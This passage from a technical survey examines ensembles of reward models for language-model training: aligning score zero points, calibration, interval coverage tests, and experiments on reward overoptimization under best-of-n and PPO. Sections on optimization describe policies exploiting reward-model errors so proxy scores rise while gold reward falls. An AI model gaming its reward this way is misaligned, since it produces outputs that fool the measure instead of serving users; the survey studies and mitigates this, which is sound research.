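With a small positive $\eta$, this penalty pulls the scores of each compared pair toward a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial, often overlooked step, because unwanted constants inflate the ensemble's spread. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need the penalty.

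The penalty acts like a prior that fixes the zero point. If the members were posterior samples under that prior, their mean would still be a posterior-mean reward. The penalty can slightly distort margins when a response appears in several pairs. If labelers compare A with B and B with C, the scores in both pairs can sum to zero only if A and C have the same score. A small $\eta$ limits the distortion.

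Subtracting a reference response's score removes the constants exactly and needs no retraining. Each member's score becomes $r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y_{\text{ref}})$. If the members are posterior samples, the mean of these differences is the posterior mean of the response's advantage over the reference, which is well defined even though the absolute reward is not. In the example where one member gives scores of 2 and 0 and another gives 12 and 10, the brief answer's advantage is 2 for both members, so the false spread disappears.

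The new spread includes any disagreement about the reference itself, so an unusual reference makes every response look uncertain. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses versions of a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, it uses an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores among 64 sampled responses. Subtracting a reference score did not change the training results on its own, as expected, since subtracting a constant doesn't change the best policy.

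### Standardizing and calibrating

Standardizing a member's scores means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, both computed on a set of held-out responses. Normalizing each member separately, as Christiano and colleagues did, is most justified when the reward models come from different sources. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows different models' scores for the same answers to a question about Wimbledon winners. One model's scores run from about −1 to −22 and another's from 0.03 to 0.08, so a raw average would depend almost entirely on the first model.

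In a deep ensemble, standardizing can give too much weight to a member that has learned little. Suppose one member's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and its margin for the brief answer is +1. A second member, which has learned little, has scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a margin of −0.2. The raw mean favors the brief answer by 0.4. Standardizing changes the margins to +0.5 and −1, so the mean then favors the long answer by 0.25.

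Standardizing each posterior sample before averaging gives the posterior mean of how many standard deviations a response's reward lies above the average. This mean ranks responses in the same order as the posterior-mean reward if every sample has the same standard deviation, but may not otherwise. A developer who only needs scores of a convenient size can average first and then standardize the result with one shift and one scale factor, which changes only the units of the posterior mean.

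Some methods standardize reward scores within each prompt. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software agents, does this because its Bradley-Terry scores have no common quality scale across tasks. It then suppresses standardized scores close to zero. Standardizing within a prompt stops prompts with large score differences from dominating training, but it also enlarges trivial differences between responses that are about equally good. The average then measures how a response compares with the others in its group rather than how much reward it would add.

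Calibrating to a common target keeps more of the information in the scores. The developer divides each member's margins by a number, called a temperature, chosen so that the member's predicted probabilities match the choices in held-out comparisons. This puts all the margins on the scale of the labelers' log-odds. If labelers agree with the first member only 88% of the time when its margin is +6, a temperature of 3 reduces that margin to +2. With the second member still at −2, the mean margin falls from 2 to 0.

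Calibrating each member separately may help if some members have inflated margins because they trained for too long. But exact posterior samples should not be calibrated one at a time, because each sample contains random variation that averaging would remove. In the earlier example, where true rewards and score noise both have variance 1, the best estimate of the true reward from a single posterior sample is half the sample's value. Calibrating each sample to the true rewards would therefore halve it, and averaging the calibrated samples would give half the posterior mean.

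It is safer to average first and then apply one temperature to the result. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that scaling a classifier's members before averaging their probabilities can change the predicted class, while calibrating the average does not. Similarly, dividing a mean margin by one positive number can correct its size but cannot change its sign.

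### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang and colleagues question whether Bradley-Terry scores measure value. Suppose one response beats a good reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. A person might barely notice the difference, but with $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10.

They start from a different goal, which is to produce responses as the reference model would if it produced only good ones. With a strength parameter $\beta$, the desired policy is

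$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

KL-penalized training on a score $u$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{u/\beta}$, so the two match when $u = \log p(\text{good} \mid x,y)$. If "good" means that a labeler would prefer the response to the chosen reference response, the score to train on is

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

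The second response's odds now rise by a factor of only 1.01. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, policies trained on transformed scores beat those trained on raw scores at every KL divergence they compared. Using the log-sigmoid without a reference score made results worse, because the unknown constant for each prompt then determines where the scores level off.

These experiments used one reward model per property. With an ensemble, the developer also has to choose whether to average before or after taking the logarithm. In the two-member example, with the long answer as the reference, the long answer scores $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. The brief answer scores $\log 0.56 = -0.58$ if the developer averages the members' probabilities first, but −1.06, which corresponds to a probability of 0.34, if the developer averages their log-probabilities. The brief answer therefore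 ranks above the long one only when the developer averages before taking the logarithm.

Wang and colleagues add log-probabilities when they combine helpfulness with harmlessness. If people judge the two properties independently, the sum is the log-probability that a response is good in both respects. But an ensemble's members are alternative estimates of one property. If they are posterior samples, the Bayesian probability that a response is good is the mean of their probabilities, so the score that matches Wang and colleagues' goal is the log of that mean. The mean of the logs is instead the posterior mean of the log-probability, and one member with a very low score can dominate it.

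Averaging probabilities before taking the log limits each member's influence. In an ensemble of five, no member can change the mean probability by more than 0.2, however extreme its score. The result is the log of a Bayesian model average. A developer who wants the expected true reward would still have to average the scores directly.

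## Testing whether ensemble intervals contain the true value

Once an ensemble's scores share a zero point, its mean and spread define an interval for each response's true reward, such as the mean plus or minus two standard deviations. If the members were posterior samples, these intervals would contain the true reward about as often as their stated probability. The fraction that do, called coverage, is therefore a test of whether the members behave like posterior samples, but only an indirect test of the mean.

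### When the truth is known

The test is simplest when the experimenter sets the true value and can measure coverage, the fraction of intervals that contain it, over many repeated trials, as *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025) does. Measuring coverage at several interval widths shows whether the intervals are too narrow at every level or only in the tails.

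In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained ten networks on 85 simulated crashes of a steel bumper beam to predict how far one point on the beam moves at each of 101 moments. On five new crashes, the ensemble's band of two standard deviations either side of the mean contained the true value only 42% of the time, against a target of about 95%. A single network using dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units at each prediction, was less accurate, but its bands contained the true value 100% of the time. The 42% is imprecise, because there were only five test crashes and the errors at different moments of one crash are closely related, but it is still far below the target.

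Some shortfall is normal in a small ensemble, even if its members are perfect. Suppose the posterior is normal and the members are $K$ exact samples from it. A 95% interval then has to allow for errors in both the mean and the spread:

$$\bar r \pm t_{K-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1 + 1/K}$$

Here $t_{K-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t-distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. With five members, the interval is $\bar r \pm 3.04s$, and the common choice of $\bar r \pm 2s$ contains the true value only 86% of the time. An interval from ten exact samples would contain it about 90% of the time by Chavare's formula, so ensemble size explains little of the drop to 42%.

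A rank check avoids both assuming a normal distribution and choosing an interval width. Given the data, the truth and $K$ exact posterior samples are $K+1$ independent draws from one distribution, so the truth is equally likely to have any rank among them. It should fall outside the members' range with probability $2/(K+1)$, or one-third for five members. If the truth lies outside the range of five members 70% of the time, the members are not posterior samples.

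For reward models, a gold reward can play the part of the truth:

1. Draw each training label at random, with the Bradley-Terry probability that the gold reward implies. If the gold model's favorite always won, the labels would not determine the scale of the true rewards.
2. Train the ensemble on these labels.
3. Subtract a reference response's score from every member's scores and from the gold reward.
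4. Count how often the intervals contain the gold reward, then repeat with new comparisons and, if possible, other gold models.

Repetition matters because posterior intervals are guaranteed to have correct coverage only on average over the prior. *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* (2024) cites the point that Bayesian intervals do not guarantee coverage for a fixed true value. In the earlier one-weight example, the exact 95% posterior interval contains a true weight of 0 in 99% of repeated datasets, but a true weight of 3 in only 41%. Averaged over the prior, coverage is exactly 95%. Poor coverage against a single gold model could therefore mean that the gold model is unusual under the prior.

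### When only choices are available

Human data contain choices but no true rewards, so a developer can check only preference probabilities. The probability for a single pair is hard to check from one label, which is consistent with any probability between 0 and 1, but a developer can ask many people about the same pair. If 88 of 100 labelers pick the brief answer, the standard error of that frequency is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to test an interval of 60% to 80%. Collecting this many labels per pair is expensive, so most tests pool pairs instead.

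*RewardUQ* turns intervals for two rewards into bounds on a preference probability. The lower bound assumes the least favorable combination:

$$\underline{p}(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(\underline{r}(x,y) - \overline{r}(x,y')\big)$$

where $\underline{r}$ and $\overline{r}$ are the lower and upper ends of the reward intervals. The method then sorts pairs into bins $B_m$ by lower bound and compares each bin's average bound with the fraction of its pairs in which labelers preferred $y$:

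$$\text{bound error} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\big(\underline{p}(B_m) - \text{frequency}(B_m),\; 0\big)$$

Only lower bounds that are too high add to the error. Each pair also appears in reverse order, so the upper bounds have the same error.

This check can miss serious failures. Suppose a bin contains 1,000 pairs with a lower bound of 60%, and the true probability is 90% for half of them and 40% for the other half. The average frequency is 65%, so the bin adds no error, although the bound is wrong for 500 pairs.

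Intervals that are far too narrow can also pass the check. Predictions are calibrated if, among all pairs with a predicted probability of 70%, labelers prefer the first response 70% of the time, and likewise for every other predicted probability. Zero-width intervals at calibrated predictions have no bound error, because each lower bound equals a prediction that is right on average. For example, if the order of the responses is random, an ensemble whose members all predict 50% for every pair is calibrated. But if the true probabilities are 88% and 12%, none of its intervals contain the true value. Conversely, a miscalibrated ensemble can have intervals that always contain the true probability, as when it predicts 70% with an interval of 50% to 90% and the true probability is always 80%.

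### Ordinary responses and selected ones

A coverage figure is an average over some set of inputs, and coverage may be quite different on other inputs. *NAE, Statistically* (2026) tested a Bayesian network that estimates probability densities, and divided its two-dimensional input space into regions. Coverage was too low in all of them and generally worst where training data were sparse. But one region with plenty of data had worse coverage than a region with a moderate amount, so distance from the data does not reliably predict where intervals fail.

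Optimization selects responses by their scores, so an interval with the right coverage on ordinary responses can have too little coverage on the responses a policy learns to produce. In the earlier best-of-100 example, true rewards and score noise both have variance 1. The interval $v \pm 1.96$ around a raw score $v$ contains the true reward of a randomly chosen response 95% of the time, but that of the highest-scoring response only about 60% of the time. The exact posterior interval, $v/2 \pm 1.39$, still contains the true reward 95% of the time after selection, for the same reason that selection does not inflate a posterior mean.

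Widening the intervals until they pass the coverage test doesn't solve this. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set the width of prediction intervals, and Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, note that its coverage guarantee holds for any underlying model. Good average coverage after this adjustment is therefore little evidence about the ensemble members. The guarantee also requires new inputs to resemble the held-out ones, and the outputs of an optimized policy may not.

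A useful test therefore measures coverage separately at several stages of optimization, using policies saved at different KL divergences or best-of-$n$ with different values of $n$. If only human choices are available, the comparisons have to include responses from the optimized policies.

### Variation from seeds and from data

A trained network's prediction $f$ depends on the dataset $D$ and on the random seed $\gamma$, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Its total variance splits into two parts:

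$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(f \mid D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[f \mid D]\big)$$

Members of a deep ensemble share one dataset, so their spread estimates only the seed variation in the first term. The spread omits the second term, which is how much the prediction would change with a new dataset. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) had already separated these two sources from model uncertainty, the gap between the truth and the best function the network could represent.

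Jiménez and colleagues estimated both terms on an artificial regression problem by training networks on 20 datasets, with 10 seeds per dataset. A ten-member ensemble reflected only the seed variation and so underestimated the total. Ensembles that trained each member on its own bootstrap resample still underestimated it.

How much uncertainty an ensemble misses depends on the task. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) measures disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. This is zero when all members agree. With two classes and plenty of data, it is approximately the variance of the predicted probability divided by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true probability. The paper proves that a bootstrap version approaches the Bayesian value as the data grow, if the model can represent the truth and the data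 identify its parameters, but those conditions are doubtful for deep networks.

They then trained a full ensemble on each of several reweighted copies of the data, which let them separate seed variation from data variation. The table sets seed variation to 1 for each task. Its last column is a rough calculation that treats disagreement as a variance. The mean of $K$ members retains all the data variation but only $1/K$ of the seed variation.

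| Task and number of members | Data variation | Ordinary ensemble's estimate | Variation left in the ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet images, 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Skin lesions, 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| News topics, 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture seed variation, which is the larger part of the uncertainty. Averaging the members removes most of this variation but leaves the variation from the data. In all four tasks, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is still larger than the variation left in the mean, so omitting data variation from the estimate need not by itself make intervals around the mean too narrow.

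Reward models that start from one pretrained network may vary less between seeds, which would make the omission more serious. Jain and Bates fine-tuned the news classifier from a small pretrained language model. It is the closest of the four to a reward model, and it shows no such reversal.

When intervals around a mean cover far too little, as Chavare's did, bias is a more likely cause than the omission of variation between datasets. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over both datasets and seeds. In Jiménez and colleagues' regression problem, the networks consistently missed a rapidly changing part of the true curve, even though their spread there was low. The networks also estimated label noise, and those estimates included much of the networks' own error. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no separate noise estimate, but margins that are too small will likewise make labelers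 look noisier than they are.

### Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs and in larger models

People often trust the spread because it tends to grow on unfamiliar inputs. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, examined why it grows. For class probabilities $p_i$, they measured uncertainty as $U = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which splits exactly:

$$U(\text{averaged prediction}) = \text{spread} + \text{average } U \text{ of the members}$$

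For instance, if two members give the brief answer probabilities of 90% and 50%, the averaged prediction has an uncertainty of 0.42. Of this, 0.34 is the average of the members' individual uncertainties and 0.08 is spread, the variance of their probabilities summed over the classes.

Abe and colleagues tested ensembles of image classifiers on familiar images and on unfamiliar ones, which came from other sources or had artificial corruptions. The members' predictions were more spread out on the unfamiliar images, but the increase came almost entirely from images on which each network was already unsure. Among images on which single members were equally uncertain, the spread was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Exact Bayesian inference in a simpler model did give more variance on unfamiliar inputs after a similar adjustment. Abe and colleagues concluded that ensemble members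 should not be treated as posterior samples, and that the ensemble is a biased approximation to the Bayesian model average.

They also found that the spread tracks how much a larger network would reduce the loss. With squared error on probabilities, the loss of the averaged prediction is lower than the members' mean loss by exactly the spread. Across individual images, the improvement from combining four small networks had a correlation of 0.81 with the improvement from using one larger network, and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. This agrees with Dern and colleagues' theory for random-feature models. A larger model can also be wrong, so a small spread may mean only that it would make the same mistake.

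Disagreement can still be informative in some problems. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* tested El Niño forecasts under simulated climate change. Disagreement among the networks reliably indicated the growth in error as conditions moved away from the training data, while the members' own uncertainty became less reliable. The image classifiers showed a different pattern, so the usefulness of the spread has to be checked for each application. Neither result establishes coverage, because the spread can rise with the error and still be much too small.

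Ensembles of larger models may also disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, called this epistemic uncertainty collapse and proved it for the simple case where each member is itself an ensemble. If single networks have a standard deviation of $s$, the averages of groups of 16 have one of $s/4$, and disagreement between groups vanishes as the groups grow. When Kirsch arranged 24 image classifiers into larger and larger groups, disagreement between the groups on unfamiliar images collapsed.

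Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average over many internal parts in a similar way. In simple networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as width increased, while accuracy stayed about the same. But disagreement became slightly better at distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing. The ranking of inputs remained while the spread shrank, and coverage depends on the size of the spread.

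The averaging explanation remains a hypothesis. Kirsch links it to very wide networks, where, on Kirsch's account, all members converge to the same function. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, members with ordinary random starts still differ, because part of each member's starting function remains after training. Collapse is therefore not inevitable, and a developer who moves to a larger reward model should measure the ensemble's spread again.

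### An early test on reward models

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) applied ensembles to human comparisons of summaries. Each member started from the same pretrained language model with a new random output layer, and was trained on a random half of the comparisons, each counted twice. The averaged predictions were well calibrated.

They then used several methods to choose which comparisons to label, up to a total of 4,096. One method picked the pairs on which members disagreed most. Another drew a random member and picked the pair that member scored highest, and a third picked pairs whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. None was significantly better than choosing at random.

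That could happen even with good uncertainty estimates, for example if all the comparisons were about equally informative. To test the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its preference probabilities as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities. For each pair, they compared the members' disagreement with the error of the averaged prediction, measured as its KL divergence from the true probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to at most 0.36 with 42, which they describe as explaining about 13% of the variation in error. Bootstrapping made no significant difference. They suspect that the members were too similar because all of them came from one pretrained model.

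A correlation of 0.36 is hard to interpret because even a correct spread can correlate weakly with the size of the error. With exact posterior samples, the spread gives only the typical size of an error, and the actual error on a given pair also depends on chance. Suppose that errors are normal with exactly the stated standard deviation, and that the logarithm of this standard deviation varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between the logarithms of spread and error size is then only 0.41. If the spread were correct and equal for every pair, there would be no correlation. Gleave and Irving's result is good evidence that their ensembles were of little use for finding individual errors, but it doesn't show how often an interval would have contained the true value.

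### A comparison on newer models

*RewardUQ* compared four ways to attach uncertainty to a reward model:

- Twenty small networks, called heads, on top of one frozen language model.
- Eight adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added throughout the language model.
- Dropout applied to a policy fine-tuned on the comparisons, which defines a reward through its probabilities relative to a reference model.
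- A single linear head with a normal approximation to its posterior.

The base models were general Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Skywork versions that developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The main training set, UltraFeedback, had about 62,000 comparisons, and the final evaluation used the RewardBench test set. A method's ranking score rose with correct predictions in which the two responses' intervals did not overlap, and fell with incorrect ones.

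The Bayesian linear head led in most settings, but the small heads did better after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods with a frozen language model benefited especially from the Skywork versions. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence. The bound error of the small heads also rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. This resembles Kirsch's collapse but doesn't confirm his explanation, because the heads had the same width on every base model.

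Most bound errors were below 0.04, but that is weak evidence about posterior samples. The intervals are the mean reward plus or minus a freely chosen multiple of the spread. *RewardUQ* used a multiple of 2 for the small heads and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. An interval of half a posterior standard deviation either side of the mean should contain the true value only 38% of the time. *RewardUQ* also used a shortcut to compute the Bayesian linear head's standard deviation. Where the data dominate the prior, the shortcut gives at most half the standard deviation of the full approximation, so the interval should contain the true value at most 20% of the time. Such intervals can still have a low bound error, because the check allows narrow intervals around calibrated predictions.

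*RewardUQ* also used calibration to choose the settings for its final comparison. For each method, it searched over training settings on UltraFeedback, applied limits of 0.05 on calibration error and 0.01 on bound error, and then chose the setting with the best ranking score. This is a reasonable way to build a usable system, but it means good calibration is partly a result of selection. RewardBench tests the methods on different prompts. However, it contains no responses that a policy found by maximizing these scores, and *RewardUQ* deliberately left out policy optimization.

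### What poor coverage implies about the mean

An interval can miss the true value because its center is wrong or because it is too narrow. In the one-weight example, anchoring without label noise and ordinary weight decay both give the correct posterior mean, but their 95% intervals contain the true value only 83% and 0% of the time, respectively. The interval $2 \pm 3$ contains it 99.8% of the time, although its center is twice the posterior mean.

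If coverage is poor when averaged over enough gold models and datasets, the ensemble members are not posterior samples under the prior that generated those gold models. A developer then can't justify the mean as an average of such samples and needs separate evidence for it. Good coverage doesn't provide that evidence, especially if someone tuned the interval width.

The direction of the misses is more informative than their number. If gold rewards fall above and below the intervals about equally often at every mean score, the spread is probably too small, but the mean may be sound. If the gold rewards of high-scoring responses nearly always fall below their intervals, the mean is too high for the responses that optimization favors.

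## Testing the ensemble mean under optimization

The most direct test of an ensemble's mean is to optimize a policy against it and measure true reward during optimization. If the mean is the posterior-mean reward, a policy with a higher mean score also has a higher expected true reward. So if true reward falls while the ensemble mean keeps rising, that is evidence against this interpretation.

### What the guarantee predicts

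A policy's expected true return equals its return under the posterior-mean reward $m$, so training that raises the return under $m$ by one point also raises the expected true return by one point. This holds however far the policy has moved from the reference model, provided the developer found the policy using only the data behind the posterior.

This has a consequence for the KL penalty. Let $\pi_1$ be the best policy under $m$ for penalty weight $\beta_1$, and $\pi_2$ the best for a smaller weight $\beta_2$. Write $J_1, J_2$ for their returns under $m$ and $K_1, K_2$ for their KL divergences. Each policy is the best for its own weight, so

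$$J_1 - \beta_1 K_1 \ge J_2 - \beta_1 K_2, \qquad J_2 - \beta_2 K_2 \ge J_1 - \beta_2 K_1$$

Adding these gives $K_2 \ge K_1$, and the right-hand inequality then gives $J_2 \ge J_1$. Weakening the penalty therefore can't lower expected true reward. If a policy trained on an ensemble mean earns more gold reward under a stronger penalty, that is also evidence against the mean being a posterior-mean reward.

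The ensemble mean and the gold reward usually have different units. Suppose that the ensemble mean is $a\,m + b(x)$ and the gold reward is $c\,r + d(x)$, with $a$ and $c$ positive. If both policies answer the same prompts, the constants cancel:

$$\text{expected gain in gold reward} = \frac{c}{a} \times \text{gain in ensemble mean}$$

A difference of scale can make the gold curve steeper or flatter, but it can't make the curve fall.

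The ratio of the two gains should also stay constant, and it can give an earlier warning than the direction. In the example where half of the responses have very noisy scores, the gain in true reward is 19% of the gain in score for best-of-2 and 10% for best-of-100. True reward keeps rising, but the ratio shrinks, so the score is not proportional to a posterior mean. But the ratio is less reliable than the direction because $a$ may differ between prompts, for instance if labelers are noisier on some topics, and this can bend the curve of gold reward against ensemble mean. It can't reverse the curve in best-of-n, since the ensemble would still pick the response with the highest posterior mean on every prompt.

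If the units do match, a developer can also measure how much the ensemble mean overstates the reward of the chosen response. For a posterior mean, the average overstatement is zero at every $n$. For ensembles in general, Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors in the mean have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, the average overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ plus any constant offset. With $v = 0.25$ and no offset, this limit is 1.5 points for best-of-100 and 2.2 for best-of-12,500.

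The argument about scale assumes that the gold reward is a linear function of the reward the labels measure. Suppose one response has a certain reward of 1, and another has a reward of 3 or 0 with equal probability. The posterior mean favors the uncertain response, at 1.5. If the gold reward compresses high values, so that 3 becomes 1.2 while 0 and 1 stay the same, the uncertain response has an expected gold reward of 0.6, below the other response's 1. Optimizing an exact posterior mean could then lower the gold reward. This can happen when the response with the higher gold score wins every training comparison, because the labels then record only the order of the gold scores.

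### Why one gold reward is not a refutation

The guarantee holds on average over possible worlds, but an experiment with one gold model tests only one of them. Suppose the posterior for the value of extra length is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Lengthening answers then raises expected reward, but in 31% of the worlds the posterior allows, it lowers the gold reward on every prompt, even though the posterior mean is exactly right.

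A single fall is therefore evidence against the mean but doesn't refute it. In this example, the probability under an exact posterior that five experiments would all show a fall, each with an independently drawn gold model and new comparisons, is only 0.3%. Retraining the policy with new random seeds doesn't add independent evidence of this kind, because the gold model is the same.

The gold model may also contain errors. These don't matter if it supplied the training labels, because the experiment then treats its scores as the truth. But some researchers train their ensembles on human comparisons and use a separate reward model only for evaluation. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in such a model is indistinguishable from an error shared by all ensemble members, since it inflates the measured error of the mean without changing how much the members disagree.

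Their remedy is to use two gold measures with independent errors. Suppose the ensemble mean has an error variance of 0.5 and each gold measure has a noise variance of 0.5. The mean's error variance then appears to be 1.0 against either measure. But the covariance between the errors measured against the two is 0.5, which is the mean's true error variance. They find this method most credible when the two measures work differently, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge model.

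### The first controlled test

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models. Their gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of responses that a 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement between labelers.

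They trained reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on these labels. An ensemble had five members, which started from one pretrained model and differed only in the random output layer and the order of the data. They compared optimization against single members with three ways of combining all five:

- the mean of the members' scores
- the minimum, so that one skeptical member is enough to hold a score down
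- the mean minus a multiple of the variance of the members' scores

For best-of-n, they drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For reinforcement learning, they ran 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes small changes to the policy.

In best-of-n with clean labels, all three ensemble scores (the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalized score) improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single model, and none showed overoptimization. With 25% of the labels flipped, the improvement was up to about 75%. But when the mean was optimized, gold reward peaked and then fell, while the other two scores still showed no overoptimization.

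The mean's success with clean labels is weaker evidence than its failure with noisy ones. Coste and colleagues found that overoptimization was hard to observe in best-of-n without label noise, even for single models, so the clean-label test was unlikely to reveal a bad score. The failure with noisy labels is also consistent with the theory of linear and very wide models: when members fit noisy labels closely, their average lacks the shrinkage of a posterior mean that accounts for noise.

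The flipped labels complicate this interpretation because they do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The better response wins 75% of the time, however much better it is. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the best Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of each comparison gives probabilities of 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C and 82% for A over C. Even an exact posterior would therefore use the wrong likelihood. The failure counts against using this ensemble's mean as the expected gold reward, but it doesn't show how much of the error came from approximating the posterior badly.

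In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, optimizing the ensemble's minimum or variance-penalized score reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Both methods ended with higher gold rewards than the ensemble mean or single models. A small KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$ was enough to prevent overoptimization for both. Single models needed $\beta = 0.2$, which noticeably lowered their gold reward.

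Coste and colleagues also looked for the penalty that gave each method its best final gold reward. With clean labels, this was 0.01 for every method. With noisy labels, it was 0.1 for the mean and still 0.01 for the others. If the ensemble mean were a posterior mean, a weaker penalty should do at least as well on average, so this is a second result against treating it as one. It is weaker evidence than the best-of-n result because 3,000 steps of PPO may not reach the best policy for each penalty.

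Their comparison of final policies shows how much the choice of score mattered. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the ensemble's policy had a higher gold score than a policy optimized against a single member when 25% of the labels were flipped.

| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance-penalized | PPO, mean | PPO, variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
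| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging was nearly as good as the variance-penalized score in best-of-n, especially for the larger models. In reinforcement learning it was clearly worse, and with the smallest reward models it hardly improved on a single member. At 44 million parameters, the mean won 57.8% of best-of-n comparisons with noisy labels even though its gold reward had already fallen from its peak, so a score that fails as an expected reward can still be better than the alternative.

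When the policy optimized the mean during reinforcement learning, the variance of the members' scores almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With a variance penalty and noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%. Coste and colleagues took this as a hint that the policy was exploiting members that overrated its responses. But a policy that maximizes a true posterior mean also ignores uncertainty and may move toward responses whose reward is uncertain. Growing disagreement is therefore a reason to check the gold reward, which is the only way to tell whether the mean was wrong.

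Adding members is unlikely to fix the problem. Final gold rewards improved noticeably from three members to four, but were mostly very similar with four and five. In the earlier equal-noise example, averaging five exact posterior samples loses some accuracy, but harder selection still raises the true reward. Having few members therefore doesn't easily explain a falling gold reward.

Ordinary validation can't replace the optimization test either. Among the five single models of 44 million parameters trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others did.

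### Later comparisons

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested an ensemble of three output heads that share one network, which needs less compute than three separate reward models. They compared it with three separate models and with a single one, using reward models of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. Under PPO, the single model's gold reward rose and then fell, as in earlier work. The three heads did about as well as the three separate models.

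Both ensembles in this replication used the minimum of their members' scores, so it doesn't test the mean. It does show that a score can give good results under optimization without being a posterior mean. The minimum of three exact samples from a normal posterior is on average 0.85 posterior standard deviations below the posterior mean. Ahmed and colleagues also found the minimum technically miscalibrated when they checked predicted preference probabilities, although they preferred it for optimization.

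Training on a more cautious score can lower the gold reward a policy reaches. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained one policy to maximize its worst-case value over a set of plausible reward functions. That policy's gold reward peaked at 0.79, while ordinary PPO on the learned score reached 1.20.

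*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) includes a mean ensemble in its comparison of reward models. Its own reward model has layers with eight parallel parts, called experts, which start as identical copies. One expert is always active, and a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training, Fu and Xue merge the experts into one ordinary network by averaging their weights. They compared this network under PPO, with a KL penalty of 0.01, against ensembles of four reward models based on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters.

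A 13-billion-parameter gold model generally scored the four-expert and six-expert versions above all the ensembles during training, while the two-expert version's curve crossed the mean's. Fu and Xue also had a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compare the final policies' responses. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Ensemble score used for the rival policy | Four-expert version: wins, losses | Six-expert version: wins, losses |
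|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.8%, 17.1% | 22.0%, 17.6% |
| Minimum | 27.0%, 9.6% | 28.3%, 11.5% |
| Variance-penalized | 16.5%, 9.6% | 23.9%, 13.7% |

The mean was the hardest of the three ensemble scores to beat, roughly the reverse of the ranking Coste and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. The difference could come from the human labels, the pretrained language model or the judge. It suggests that the mean's weakness relative to cautious scores depends on the setting.

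The two measures of quality also give different results for the four-expert version. The gold model mostly scored it above the mean ensemble, while GPT-4.1 nano preferred the ensemble's policy slightly more often. Fu and Xue trained the gold model on the same human preferences as the reward models, so it may have learned some of the same mistakes. The gold model would then miss those mistakes in a policy's responses, while the errors it doesn't share with the reward models would make the ensemble look worse than it is. A mean ensemble can also score higher than other methods while its own gold reward is falling. The experiment is therefore more useful for ranking methods than for testing whether the mean is an expected reward.

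### Reward models with an explicit posterior

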